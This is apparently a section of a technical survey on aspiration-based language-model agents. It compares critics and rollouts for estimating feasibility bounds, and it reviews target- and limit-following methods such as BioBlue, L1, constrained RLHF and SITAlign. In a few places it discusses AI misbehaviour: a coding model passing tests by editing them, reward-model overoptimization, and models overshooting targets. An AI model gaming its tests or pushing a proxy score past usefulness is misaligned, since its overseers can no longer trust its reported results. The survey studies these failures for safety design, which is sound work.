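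According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well. Critics need extra memory, complicate training and often give unreliable estimates. *GRPO-λ* (2025) adds that developers often start the critic from a reward model, which was not trained to predict the policy's expected return.

GRPO's group average also estimates value, but only for the start of the task. It does not estimate what the agent can still achieve after its tenth tool call, for example. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that such averages generally cannot replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning, although methods without critics have worked well for language models.

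Critics may come back into use as episodes require more compute. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well and GRPO used less compute. These results come from one training run per setting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

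A critic trained this way could provide the upper bound. Bounds need not be optimal, so the value of the trained model's usual behavior is enough. Wei and colleagues also trained their critics on the outcomes of whole episodes, which avoids the slow growth of estimates that probably hampered Dumas's agents. However, their critics were given the target state and the hidden tests that grade each task. A deployed agent has access to neither, so a critic for an aspiration-based agent would have to work without them.

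### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured a critic's errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and estimated the true value of each step by letting the model finish the solution 256 times. The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate at most 65 percent of the time. For most of the training, the critic picked the best of five sampled next steps little more often than chance.

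The critics explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns across the tasks, so they looked well trained by the usual measure. A critic can achieve this by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell which of two next steps is better.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, found a similar weakness in agents that do household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website. The critic ranked alternative actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the episode, and its rankings were close to chance for the earliest decisions. In the mathematics problems, by contrast, prediction errors grew toward the end of the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorized typical beginnings. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their findings need not conflict, but they give little reason to trust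 a critic throughout an episode.

#### Larger critics and critics that reason

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between runs of the same size. Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary critic does too little sequential computation because it must produce its estimate in a single pass through the network. They therefore built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.

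This helped with picking the best of several candidate steps:

| Number of candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

For an aspiration-based agent, the size of the critic's errors matters more than the ranking. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053, or from 0.26 to 0.23 after taking square roots. Even the better critic's estimate of a success rate was therefore typically off by more than 20 percentage points. The score's coarse scale adds further error, because a critic that can output 0.9 or 1 but nothing in between can't represent a bound of 0.95.

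Shan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a general-purpose model, to estimate the chance of success. Its mean squared error was 0.129, even when the prompt gave the size and recent average reward of the model it was judging. They attribute this to GPT-5 having too little information about that model. A value is defined for a particular policy, so a critic that judges a solution well may still estimate poorly how likely a given model is to finish it. An aspiration-based agent with two reference policies would need estimates for both.

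#### Checking whether a critic is usable

Liu and colleagues give the critic a second output that predicts whether the agent will complete the task. During training, they compare its squared error with that of a constant guess. If 30 percent of episodes succeed, always predicting 0.3 gives an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A critic with an error of 0.15 reduces this by 29 percent. They use this percentage reduction and a second figure to set the weight given to the critic's predictions.

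A designer could use the same test before trusting a critic's bounds, but should run it separately for early and late decisions, because a good average could hide the weakness at long distances. The designer should also check the average signed error, since a critic that is always 0.05 too high can pass this test.

### What sampling costs

An agent can also estimate bounds without a critic. It runs many rollouts, in each of which it takes a candidate action and lets the reference policy finish the episode. After n rollouts, the standard error of an estimated success rate p is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a success rate of 50 percent, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 0.05. Estimating two bounds for each of four candidate actions then takes 800 rollouts per decision, and halving the standard error would take 3,200.

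A standard error of 0.05 is still fairly large. Suppose the bounds are 0 and 0.5 and the aspiration is 0.4, so the relative aspiration should be 0.8. If the agent estimates the upper bound as 0.45, it gets 0.89 instead, and if it estimates 0.55, it gets 0.73.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine rollouts per state, and 70 to 90 percent of their estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. The estimates were probably this accurate because success is nearly certain or nearly impossible from many states in a mathematical solution, and the standard error is small for those states. With nine rollouts, it is 0.17 for a state with a 50 percent success rate. Replacing the critic with these rollouts made each round of training take up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for a smaller one, but the models still reached PPO's best accuracy in less time overall.

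Rollouts for an agent with tools are longer, and the results of Wei and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the GPU time they need. Their GRPO run with 512 attempts per update took 342 GPU-hours for 200 updates, and generating the attempts accounts for about 80 percent of GRPO's GPU time in these tasks. Each attempt therefore takes about 10 GPU-seconds to generate, for a model with only 4 billion parameters. At that rate, 800 full-length rollouts take about 2 GPU-hours. An episode has about 28 turns, and rollouts from later turns are shorter, so sampling at every turn would take about 30 GPU-hours per episode. That is as much GPU time as 11,000 ordinary episodes, not counting running the tools.

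The larger obstacle is that tools change things outside the model's text. In mathematics, the program can return to any earlier state by giving the model the same text again. For a command-line agent, it would also have to restore every file. It can't take back an email or a payment, so for such actions it would need a simulator or records of earlier episodes.

### Stopping as the lower reference policy

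The lower bound in SatisfIA's basic algorithm comes from a policy that minimizes the metric. A developer could train a second model to do this, for example by making as many software tests fail as possible. The first model's data would be of little use in this additional training run, which would produce a model that is good at sabotage.

Stopping is a much simpler lower policy. If the metric changes only when the agent acts, the value of stopping is exactly 0 in every state, and the lower bound after an action is the amount that action immediately adds to the metric. Computing this bound requires no second model and no rollouts of the rest of the episode, so the number of rollouts per decision falls from 800 to at most 400. The lower bound can then be wrong only if the agent wrongly forecasts an action's immediate result.

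This choice narrows the feasibility interval, but the extreme values it excludes are usually ones that nobody needs. For example, a user who wants an agent to spend €50 doesn't need a policy that pushes spending below zero by obtaining refunds on earlier purchases.

Stopping isn't always harmless or worth 0. If the agent has rented a server for €2 an hour, the costs continue after the agent stops. If it has moved half of a customer database, stopping could leave both copies unusable. The lower policy should then be a short routine that returns the server or undoes the move before stopping. The designer would have to estimate the value of this routine, which should be much easier than estimating how badly an agent could do, because the routine is the same few steps each time.

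### Tokens, tool calls or subtasks

The algorithm can mix actions at different levels. Suppose the estimates lead to an error of 0.01 in the same direction at every decision, for a metric between 0 and 1:

| The agent mixes | Decisions per episode | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Tens of thousands | No useful limit |
| Tool calls | About 28 | 0.28 |
| Subtasks | About 5 | 0.05 |

Tokens are a poor level for other reasons too. Most don't affect the metric, but a single digit in an order form can change it a lot. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even among whole reasoning steps, most barely change the chance of success. Forcing an unlikely token into a sentence could also make the model continue with nonsense.

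The agent affects the world through tool calls, and each is a complete action that the program can inspect before carrying it out. The model can choose many of these calls itself, such as opening a file. The program only has to mix calls that change the metric or have lasting effects.

The calls the model proposes may all have expected returns below the upper bound. Suppose the model succeeds half of the time on average, but none of its four proposed calls has a success rate above 40 percent. No mixture of them can meet an aspiration of 0.5. The program can avoid this by adding the option of letting the model draw a new call at random. Before the draw, this option's expected return equals the model's average, so the upper bound is always within reach.

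Subtasks require the fewest estimates. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches an AI system that splits a complex task into two or more levels of subtasks. SatisfIA's framework also lets an agent give a subtask to another agent as one of its actions. The first agent treats the second as part of its environment and sees only what the second agent reports back.

An agent that should spend €10,000 on a conference could ask one subagent to spend €6,000 on the venue and another to spend €4,000 on everything else. If the venue costs €6,500, the main agent can lower the second subagent's aspiration to €3,500. The subagents need not meet their aspirations exactly, as long as the main agent knows how they behave. If a subagent responsible for food spends €3,300 on average when asked to spend €3,000, the main agent can use €3,300 in its bounds.

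If the program sets aspirations only for subtasks, it no longer controls what happens within them. An agent booking a venue could meet its budget by cancelling someone else's booking. A reasonable compromise is to set aspirations for subtasks but still check individual calls that would be hard to reverse.

### Recruiting twelve people

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to recruit about 12 people for a product test. Extra volunteers would have to be turned away, so more is not better. The metric is the number of people who accept. The agent may make two tool calls and has four ways of finding people:

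- writing to people from earlier tests, which brings 6 or 10 acceptances with equal probability
- posting on a forum, which brings 10 on average
- writing to a short waiting list, which brings 3 on average
- writing to all customers, which brings 50 on average.

These figures come from records of earlier recruitment, because the agent can't send hundreds of trial emails. The lower policy is stopping. The upper policy posts on the forum or, if the agent has already done so, writes to people from earlier tests. This gives the following intervals for the first call:

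| First call | Then stops | Then follows the upper policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting list | 3 | 13 |
| Earlier tests | 8 | 18 |
| Forum | 10 | 18 |
| All customers | 50 | 60 |

The aspiration of 12 lies within the intervals for the waiting list, earlier tests and the forum, so the agent can choose any of these without mixing. Suppose a safety criterion favors people from earlier tests. The relative aspiration for writing to them is λ = (12 − 8) / (18 − 8) = 0.4.

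The program sends the messages, and either 6 or 10 people accept. In both cases the agent could now add between 0 and 10 more on average, so the new aspiration is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The waiting list brings 3 and the forum brings 10, so the agent posts on the forum with probability (4 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 1/7 and otherwise writes to the waiting list. It then stops because it has used both calls. The expected number of participants is 8 + 6/7 × 3 + 1/7 × 10 = 12.

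The subtraction rule would also work here, because the program can count acceptances after the first call. If 10 people had accepted, the remaining aspiration would be 2, so the agent would write to the waiting list with probability 2/3 and otherwise stop. If only 6 had accepted, it would use the forum more often, with probability 3/7. The average would still be 12, but individual results would tend to be closer to it.

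The choice of action can also limit the damage from a bad estimate. Suppose the forum actually brings only 5 people. The agent that starts with earlier participants and uses the rescaling rule still gets 11.3 on average, because it rarely posts on the forum. If it started with the forum instead, it would have a relative aspiration of (12 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.25 and a new aspiration of 2 after the post, so it would end up with 7. An agent should therefore prefer actions whose consequences it can estimate well, at least among equally safe actions.

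### How close existing agents come

The method in *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already has much of this structure. At each step, a language model proposes several tool calls, and a separate network estimates each call's chance of leading to success before the program carries one out. The separate estimates matter because, in a preliminary test, the model's preferred tool had a lower success rate than an alternative at 49 percent of the decision points studied.

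Replacing the choice of the highest score with a mixture would be easy. The network's estimates are the harder part, because they come from three kinds of data that measure different things: success rates in recorded episodes, another language model's guesses, and values from a simplified simulator that multiplies made-up success probabilities along a sequence of tools. In that simulator, a sequence of five tools and the four transitions between them, all with a probability of 0.9, has a value of 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. Such numbers can help to rank tools even if the real success rate is 80 percent, but they would be misleading as bounds because the combined data don't describe the value of any single policy.

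The method also multiplies each estimate by a measure of the network's confidence in it. This makes sense for a maximizer meant to avoid uncertain options. But an aspiration-based agent would misjudge its bounds if a confidence of 0.5 turned an estimated success rate of 0.8 into 0.4. It should instead use the confidence to decide which candidates to consider, as in the choice between earlier participants and the forum.

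The critics described here are all used to raise reward or success rates rather than to meet a target. It is uncertain whether anyone has built a language-model agent that runs the complete algorithm. The preprint searches on 4 December 2026 were for SatisfIA's experiments with deep networks, so they don't establish whether such an agent exists.

### The model that proposes actions was trained to maximize

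An aspiration-based program only chooses among its language model's proposals. If the model learned by maximizing reward, those proposals may already contain the behavior that training rewarded, so the program might seem pointless. For example, a coding model that has learned to pass tests by editing them might do so in every proposal.

The expected return would still match the aspiration, but the theorem doesn't cover side effects. For example, a model with an aspiration of 12 participants could still write dishonest invitations.

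How the program chooses among the model's proposals still matters. Suppose 20 percent of proposals are harmful, and these also have the highest estimated values. A program that takes the proposal with the highest estimated value out of four independent ones picks a harmful one if any of the four is harmful, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. A program that chooses among the four at random picks a harmful one 20 percent of the time. An aspiration-based program with a moderate target can stay near 20 percent, because it does not favor the highest value. It loses this advantage if its target is close to the upper bound.

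The aspiration therefore avoids adding a second round of optimization to the one in training, but it doesn't undo the first. Designers could reduce the effect of that first round by taking proposals from a model that has had less reinforcement learning, or by checking each proposal with a safety criterion. However, a less trained model may be less capable, and a check can miss unsafe proposals. SatisfIA avoids the problem by assumption, since one of its working hypotheses excludes designs in which a single large network represents the policy. A language model that only predicts the consequences of actions would fit this approach better than one that also proposes them.

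Using a language model as a critic creates a related risk. Shan and colleagues' critic estimates how well the agent will do from the text the agent has written. If training rewards the agent for text that sounds promising, these estimates may become too high. Developers should compare them with the results of actual rollouts before deployment.

### An average doesn't prevent a single bad episode

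The recruiting agent could also have met its aspiration with a gamble like the one in the climate example. It could have emailed all customers with probability 12/50, or 24 percent, and otherwise done nothing. The company would then get either no participants, or about 50 participants and complaints from customers who didn't want the email.

If a metric can't be negative, its average limits how often it can be extremely high. By Markov's inequality, a total with an average of 12 can reach 50 or more in at most 12/50, or 24 percent, of episodes. The gamble would reach this limit if the email always brought exactly 50 people, so the theorem allows no stronger guarantee. A limit of 24 percent is far too weak for a harm that should happen at most once in a million episodes.

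The agent can avoid this gamble by preferring actions whose intervals contain the aspiration, as it did when it wrote to earlier participants. This is a sensible default, but if stopping and writing to all customers were the only options, the agent would have to gamble or reject the task. It should reject the task if the user cares about each result, not just the average.

An agent can't rely on later corrections either. In Li and colleagues' preliminary test, going back one step could not rescue 95 percent of failed episodes, and going back four steps could not rescue 76 percent. The agent may have made the decisive mistake many calls before it has evidence that something is wrong.

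A language-model agent would therefore need limits on individual actions as well as an aspiration. The program could refuse any email to more than 100 people, whatever the model proposes, and remove such actions before it calculates the bounds. If it removed them afterwards, the upper bound might depend on results the agent isn't allowed to produce, and the agent would accept aspirations it can't meet.

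## How language models behave when given a target or a limit

Researchers have steered language models toward a target or limit by stating it in the prompt, rewarding the model for meeting it during training, and adjusting the model's word choices as it writes. None of the methods tested so far calculates feasibility intervals or passes an aspiration from step to step, but the tests show how well a model can keep to a target without doing either, and how it fails.

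### Asking for a target in the prompt

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep a quantity near a target over a long task. In a simple text simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had to regulate a level inside an imaginary body. At each of 100 steps, the model chooses how much to add, and then the level changes by a random amount between −5 and 3. If the model adds nothing, the level therefore falls by an average of 1 per step. The model can't subtract, so when the level is too high, it has to wait for it to fall.

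The model receives a reward of 1 for each unit it adds. If the level is more than 10 away from the target, it also receives a penalty of 10 times the distance. After every step, it sees the reward, the penalty and the full history of the episode. Overshooting by more than 10 lowers the total score, because each unit beyond that limit adds 1 to the reward once but 10 to the penalty at every step until it is gone.

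Each model played ten episodes of every task. With a single target, both models mostly succeeded, and the few failures were mild. Another task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In this task, both models sometimes raised one level far above its target. In three of GPT-4o mini's episodes, the first level ended within 5 of its target while the second ended 131, 227 and 10,978 above it. In the worst of these, the model added up to 325 units at a time near the end, although each step brought a penalty of about 110,000.

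Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these episodes to illustrate failures and don't report an overall failure rate. The models did well to the end in some other episodes. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The prompt also included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which might lead a model to add more, even though the best rewards came from staying near the target.

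#### Maximizing or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimizers but do not claim to know the cause. One of their hypotheses is that the models fall back on maximizing when uncertain. Another is that they continue the pattern of their own earlier answers.

The published steps fit the second hypothesis at least as well. In the worst episode, GPT-4o mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units to the second level, and the additions kept growing by 5, with a few interruptions, until they reached 325. The prompt set no upper limit, so a model maximizing its additions could have added a million units at once. In the episode that ended 227 above the target, the additions rose to 10 and then fell by one at a time to 3, although the level was more than 200 too high throughout.

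GPT-4o mini also took too little in a task where more would have been better. It had to harvest from a stock that regrows up to a maximum of 20. In one episode, it ended up repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock was full. Under the simulation's growth formula, it could have taken 5 at every step and the stock would still have refilled completely.

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes favored one total too heavily when it had to divide 10 units per step between two. An even split is best because each extra unit is worth less as its total grows. In one episode, the model gave all 10 units to the first total from the eleventh step onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Splitting the same units evenly would have earned about a third more, not counting a separate penalty for imbalance. Adding a sentence about the benefit of balance to the prompt improved the results but did not prevent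 such failures.

Whatever the cause, putting a target in the prompt works less well than storing it as a variable in a program. A program could store both targets, compare them with the current levels, and include "add nothing" among the candidate actions at every step. It would have to intervene early, because a surplus of 227 takes over 200 steps to disappear on its own, more than twice the length of an episode.

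### Training a model to write to a given length

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and longer reasoning costs more. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with a random number between 100 and 4,000, and rewarded each answer by

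reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|.

The model learned with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so a miss of that size raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. Training therefore maximizes a compromise between correctness and closeness to the target length. Aggarwal and Welleck set the balance by choosing a penalty factor of 0.0003 per token, and a larger factor would give length more weight.

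#### How close the answers come

They tested the model, called L1-Exact, with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The table gives two errors as percentages of the requested length. The first compares the average length of all answers with the request, so long and short answers can cancel out. The second is the root mean square error, which reflects how far individual answers miss:

| Questions | Average length | Individual answers | Average length after more training | Individual answers after more training |
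|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

If the mathematics figures applied equally to every length, answers to a request for 2,048 tokens would average within about 60 tokens of the target, but a typical answer would miss by almost 400. The same difference separates SatisfIA's theorem from the stricter test applied to DηN in Pong. L1-Exact does well on the average and only moderately on individual answers, although its training penalized each answer's error separately.

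This training did not include the other two kinds of questions. On general-knowledge questions, the two errors are almost equal before the additional training, which suggests that most answers missed the requested length in the same direction. The largest errors were on requests for long reasoning, which Aggarwal and Welleck consider mostly unnecessary for such questions. The model probably stopped early because more reasoning was not useful. A user could compensate by asking for more tokens than needed, but would first have to measure the error for each kind of question and each length.

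The additional 500 steps of training roughly halved the error for general reasoning but slightly lowered accuracy at high token counts. Aggarwal and Welleck think the model had come to follow the requested length too strictly to use extra tokens on hard problems.

#### Enforcing the length from outside

Length is an unusually easy metric to control. Every token adds exactly 1 to the total, nothing random happens between tokens, and the model can stop at any time. A program could count tokens and enforce the target.

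An earlier method called S1 does this by cutting off the reasoning when the tokens run out and inserting the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it tries to stop too soon. L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1's at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to S1 interrupting the model in the middle of a thought, whereas L1 learned to plan for the available length. An outside program can therefore meet an exact token total and still make the answer worse. This is another reason for an aspiration-based program to choose among complete tool calls or subtasks instead of tokens.

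#### From a target to a ceiling

Most users want a correct answer that doesn't cost too much, and don't care whether it takes exactly 2,048 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version, L1-Max, with a different reward. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a correct answer that uses exactly the permitted number of tokens. Correct answers get more if they are shorter and less if they are longer, within limits of 0 and 1. With the same factor of 0.0003 per token, the reward for a correct answer is 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under the limit and 0.2 at 1,000 over.

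L1-Max matched the accuracy of a comparable model without length control, while L1-Exact was about 1 percent below it. L1-Max often needed only half as many tokens as L1-Exact because it could answer easy problems briefly. But its reward increases as answers get shorter, up to a point, so it favors saving tokens even when an answer is already within the limit. The limit is also soft, since a correct answer that slightly exceeds it still earns more than a wrong one.

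The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model with both rewards, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The developers first trained the model for about 300 steps to hit the limit exactly, as preparation for about 100 steps of training to stay below it.

### Stopping where a score ceases to track quality

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between responses to predict how much people will like a new one. The reward model is an imperfect measure, so Goodhart's law applies.

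Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold-standard model's judgments and then optimized against it. Pushing the second model's score too far could lower the gold-standard score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still calls this problem a central concern and advises developers to check a trained model with human judgments not used in training.

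In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to stop training from pushing scores past the point where they are useful. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They estimated actual quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

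Their method has two stages. They first train models to maximize one score or the other and record the quality during training. Quality rises and then falls, and they call the score at which it peaks the proxy point. Because the two scores influence each other, they also fit a surface to the quality at different combinations of scores and take its highest point. Using this joint point gave better results than choosing the two points separately.

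In the second stage, Moskovitz and colleagues train a new model to keep both average scores at their proxy points. Each score has a Lagrange multiplier, as in constrained reinforcement learning for robots, but here the multiplier can also become negative, so that training pushes a score back down when it is too high. While meeting both targets, the model should stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is small if the two models assign similar probabilities to the next token.

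#### Targets, floors and ceilings

They compared this method with several alternatives, using five training runs for most tests:

| What training does with the two scores | What else it pursues | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Holds both averages at the proxy points | Closeness to the original model | Best at the end, by a small margin |
| Keeps both averages at or above the points | Closeness to the original model | Almost as good |
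| Maximizes them but keeps each below its point | Limited distance from the original model | Worse, probably because training was unstable |
| Penalizes squared distance from the points, with fixed weights | Nothing | Worse |
| Maximizes their weighted sum | Limited distance from the original model | Worse |

With the floor, the intent score continued to rise past its proxy point, which may explain the slightly lower quality.

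The version trained only to reach the two targets also did worse. Many models can reach the same two averages, and nothing in this training favored one that still writes well. This version also used fixed weights, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits SatisfIA's advice to pair an aspiration with a second criterion. Closeness to the original model resembles Dima and colleagues' criterion of little deviation from a default policy, although Moskovitz and colleagues optimize it strictly instead of only favoring it.

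These experiments directly support the argument from Goodhart's law, because models that aimed for a moderate score produced higher-quality replies than models that maximized the score. The support is limited, since the experiments used one small language model, one task and two scores, and no people judged the replies.

The target also has to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set both targets 10 percent lower, quality rose faster at first but leveled off too soon. With both targets 10 percent higher, training put too little weight on staying close to the original model and pushed the scores beyond their useful range. Finding the right targets requires some way to measure actual quality, although the reward model was supposed to replace such measurements.

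They greatly reduced the training needed for this search by adjusting the targets during a single run. The program tries a few pairs of targets, measures the quality each pair leads to, and moves toward better ones. This gave good results, but the range of suitable pairs was small, so even the first guesses had a fair chance of working.

Early in training, the value estimates were inaccurate, so checks based on them could wrongly show that a score was on target. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the rewards the model received instead. This worked better, as in Dumas's experiments.

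#### What the mathematics guarantees

Under simplifying assumptions, the average of all the policies produced during training is guaranteed to approach a solution. The last policy, which is the one a developer would use, has no such guarantee. For example, scores could swing between too high and too low forever while their average over time is correct.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a convergence result for the final policy. However, its targets are minimum scores for secondary goals, and the model still maximizes its main score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a new method with that of Moskovitz and colleagues. The paper replaces the two simple scores with one reward model built from a language model, which is closer to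 how developers train today.

### Limiting the scores while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that needs no further training of the language model. The user names one score to maximize and sets a minimum for each of the others. For example, a response should be as helpful as possible while its expected harmlessness score is at least −12.

The program picks each token as follows:

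1. It samples ten candidate tokens from the language model.
2. For each candidate, it lets a model finish the response and scores the result. These rollouts estimate Q₁, the expected helpfulness, and Q₂, the expected harmlessness.
3. It calculates a multiplier m for the floor, using an approximation because an exact solution would take too long.
4. It multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp((Q₁ + m · Q₂) / β), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.

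The constant β determines how closely the program follows the original model. With β = 1, if one candidate's weighted sum is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7. The rollouts take a lot of computation, since even one per candidate and score would mean 4,000 rollouts for a 200-token response.

#### Choosing a floor

The floor of −12 comes from a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model gave this model's responses harmlessness scores between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. Raising the score further therefore seemed to have little benefit. But even if every response met this floor, up to one in ten might still be harmful.

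The main experiments compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. GPT-4 judged how often each method's response was at least as good as an ordinary model's. On a collection of safety-related prompts, SITAlign's helpfulness rate was 22.3 percent higher than the other method's. Its harmlessness rate was lower but met the required 50 percent. SITAlign also did better on the main score in two further tasks, one with a minimum for humor and one with a minimum for the faithfulness of summaries.

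These results show that accepting a lower secondary score can allow a higher main score, but not how often individual responses fell below −12. SITAlign maximizes helpfulness, so errors in the helpfulness reward model can still lead it to pick worse responses. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* doesn't establish whether floors of this kind reduce overoptimization.

#### The same floor at every step

SITAlign applies the original floor again at each token, so the average can fall below the floor even with perfect estimates. SatisfIA's algorithm instead adjusts the aspiration to the situation.

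Suppose a response can begin with one of two words. After the first word, the harmlessness score can still reach 0. After the second, which tends to lead to a more helpful answer, it can reach at most −24. A floor of −12 lets the program use each word half the time, since the average of 0 and −24 is −12. If it draws the first word, the floor is still −12, so it may give up harmlessness for helpfulness until the expected score is −12. If it draws the second word, it can score no higher than −24. The overall average can therefore fall to −18, below the floor.

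SatisfIA's algorithm with an aspiration of −12 would avoid this. The first word's interval contains −12, but the nearest end of the second word's interval is −24, so the algorithm would always use the first word and aim for −12 from there.

SITAlign's published guarantees don't rule out such a shortfall. They limit how far the method falls behind the best possible policy on the sum of the main score, the weighted floors and closeness to the original model. A policy can do well on this sum and still miss a floor.

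### Comparing the methods with the aspiration algorithm

Only some of these methods try to hit a value, and most still maximize something:

| Method | Target or limit | What it still maximizes | What is proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatisfIA's algorithm | Average equal to the target | Nothing when it chooses actions | The average is exact if the bounds are |
| Prompts in *BioBlue* | Levels near their targets at every step | Rewards, according to the prompt | Nothing |
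| L1-Exact | Requested length for each answer | Correctness minus length error | Nothing |
| L1-Max | Soft ceiling on length | Correct answers, with a bonus for brevity | Nothing |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, exact targets | Average scores equal to the proxy points | Closeness to the original model | Convergence on average over training, under simplifying assumptions |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, floors | Average scores at or above the proxy points | Closeness to the original model | The same |
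| SITAlign | Floor for each secondary score | The main score | A limit on the loss in the combined objective |

The exact-target version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method is the closest to an aspiration-based agent. It trains the model to reach given averages of two metrics while otherwise staying near a default policy. The main practical difference is that the targets are fixed during training, so a user must retrain the model to change them.

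L1 shows that a trained model can accept different targets without retraining. During training, each problem came with a random target length, much as each DηN training episode started with a random stock. One could train a model in the same way to accept different targets for a reward-model score. L1's results on unfamiliar questions suggest that such a model might miss its targets by a wide margin on tasks it wasn't trained on.

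None of the methods checks in advance whether the model can reach the target. If the target in Moskovitz and colleagues' training were too high to reach, the multiplier would stay high and training would push the score up as far as it could, much as DηN did in Pong with a target of 4.

The methods also depend on different information. L1's training uses the actual length of each answer, and Moskovitz and colleagues' training uses the scores that responses actually receive. Neither needs accurate estimates of what the model could achieve under other policies. SITAlign needs estimates of future scores for every candidate token, so its requirements are closer to those of SatisfIA's algorithm, though its goal is different. These estimates come from rollouts of a baseline model, not of the adjusted policy that writes the response, so they can be wrong even with unlimited samples.
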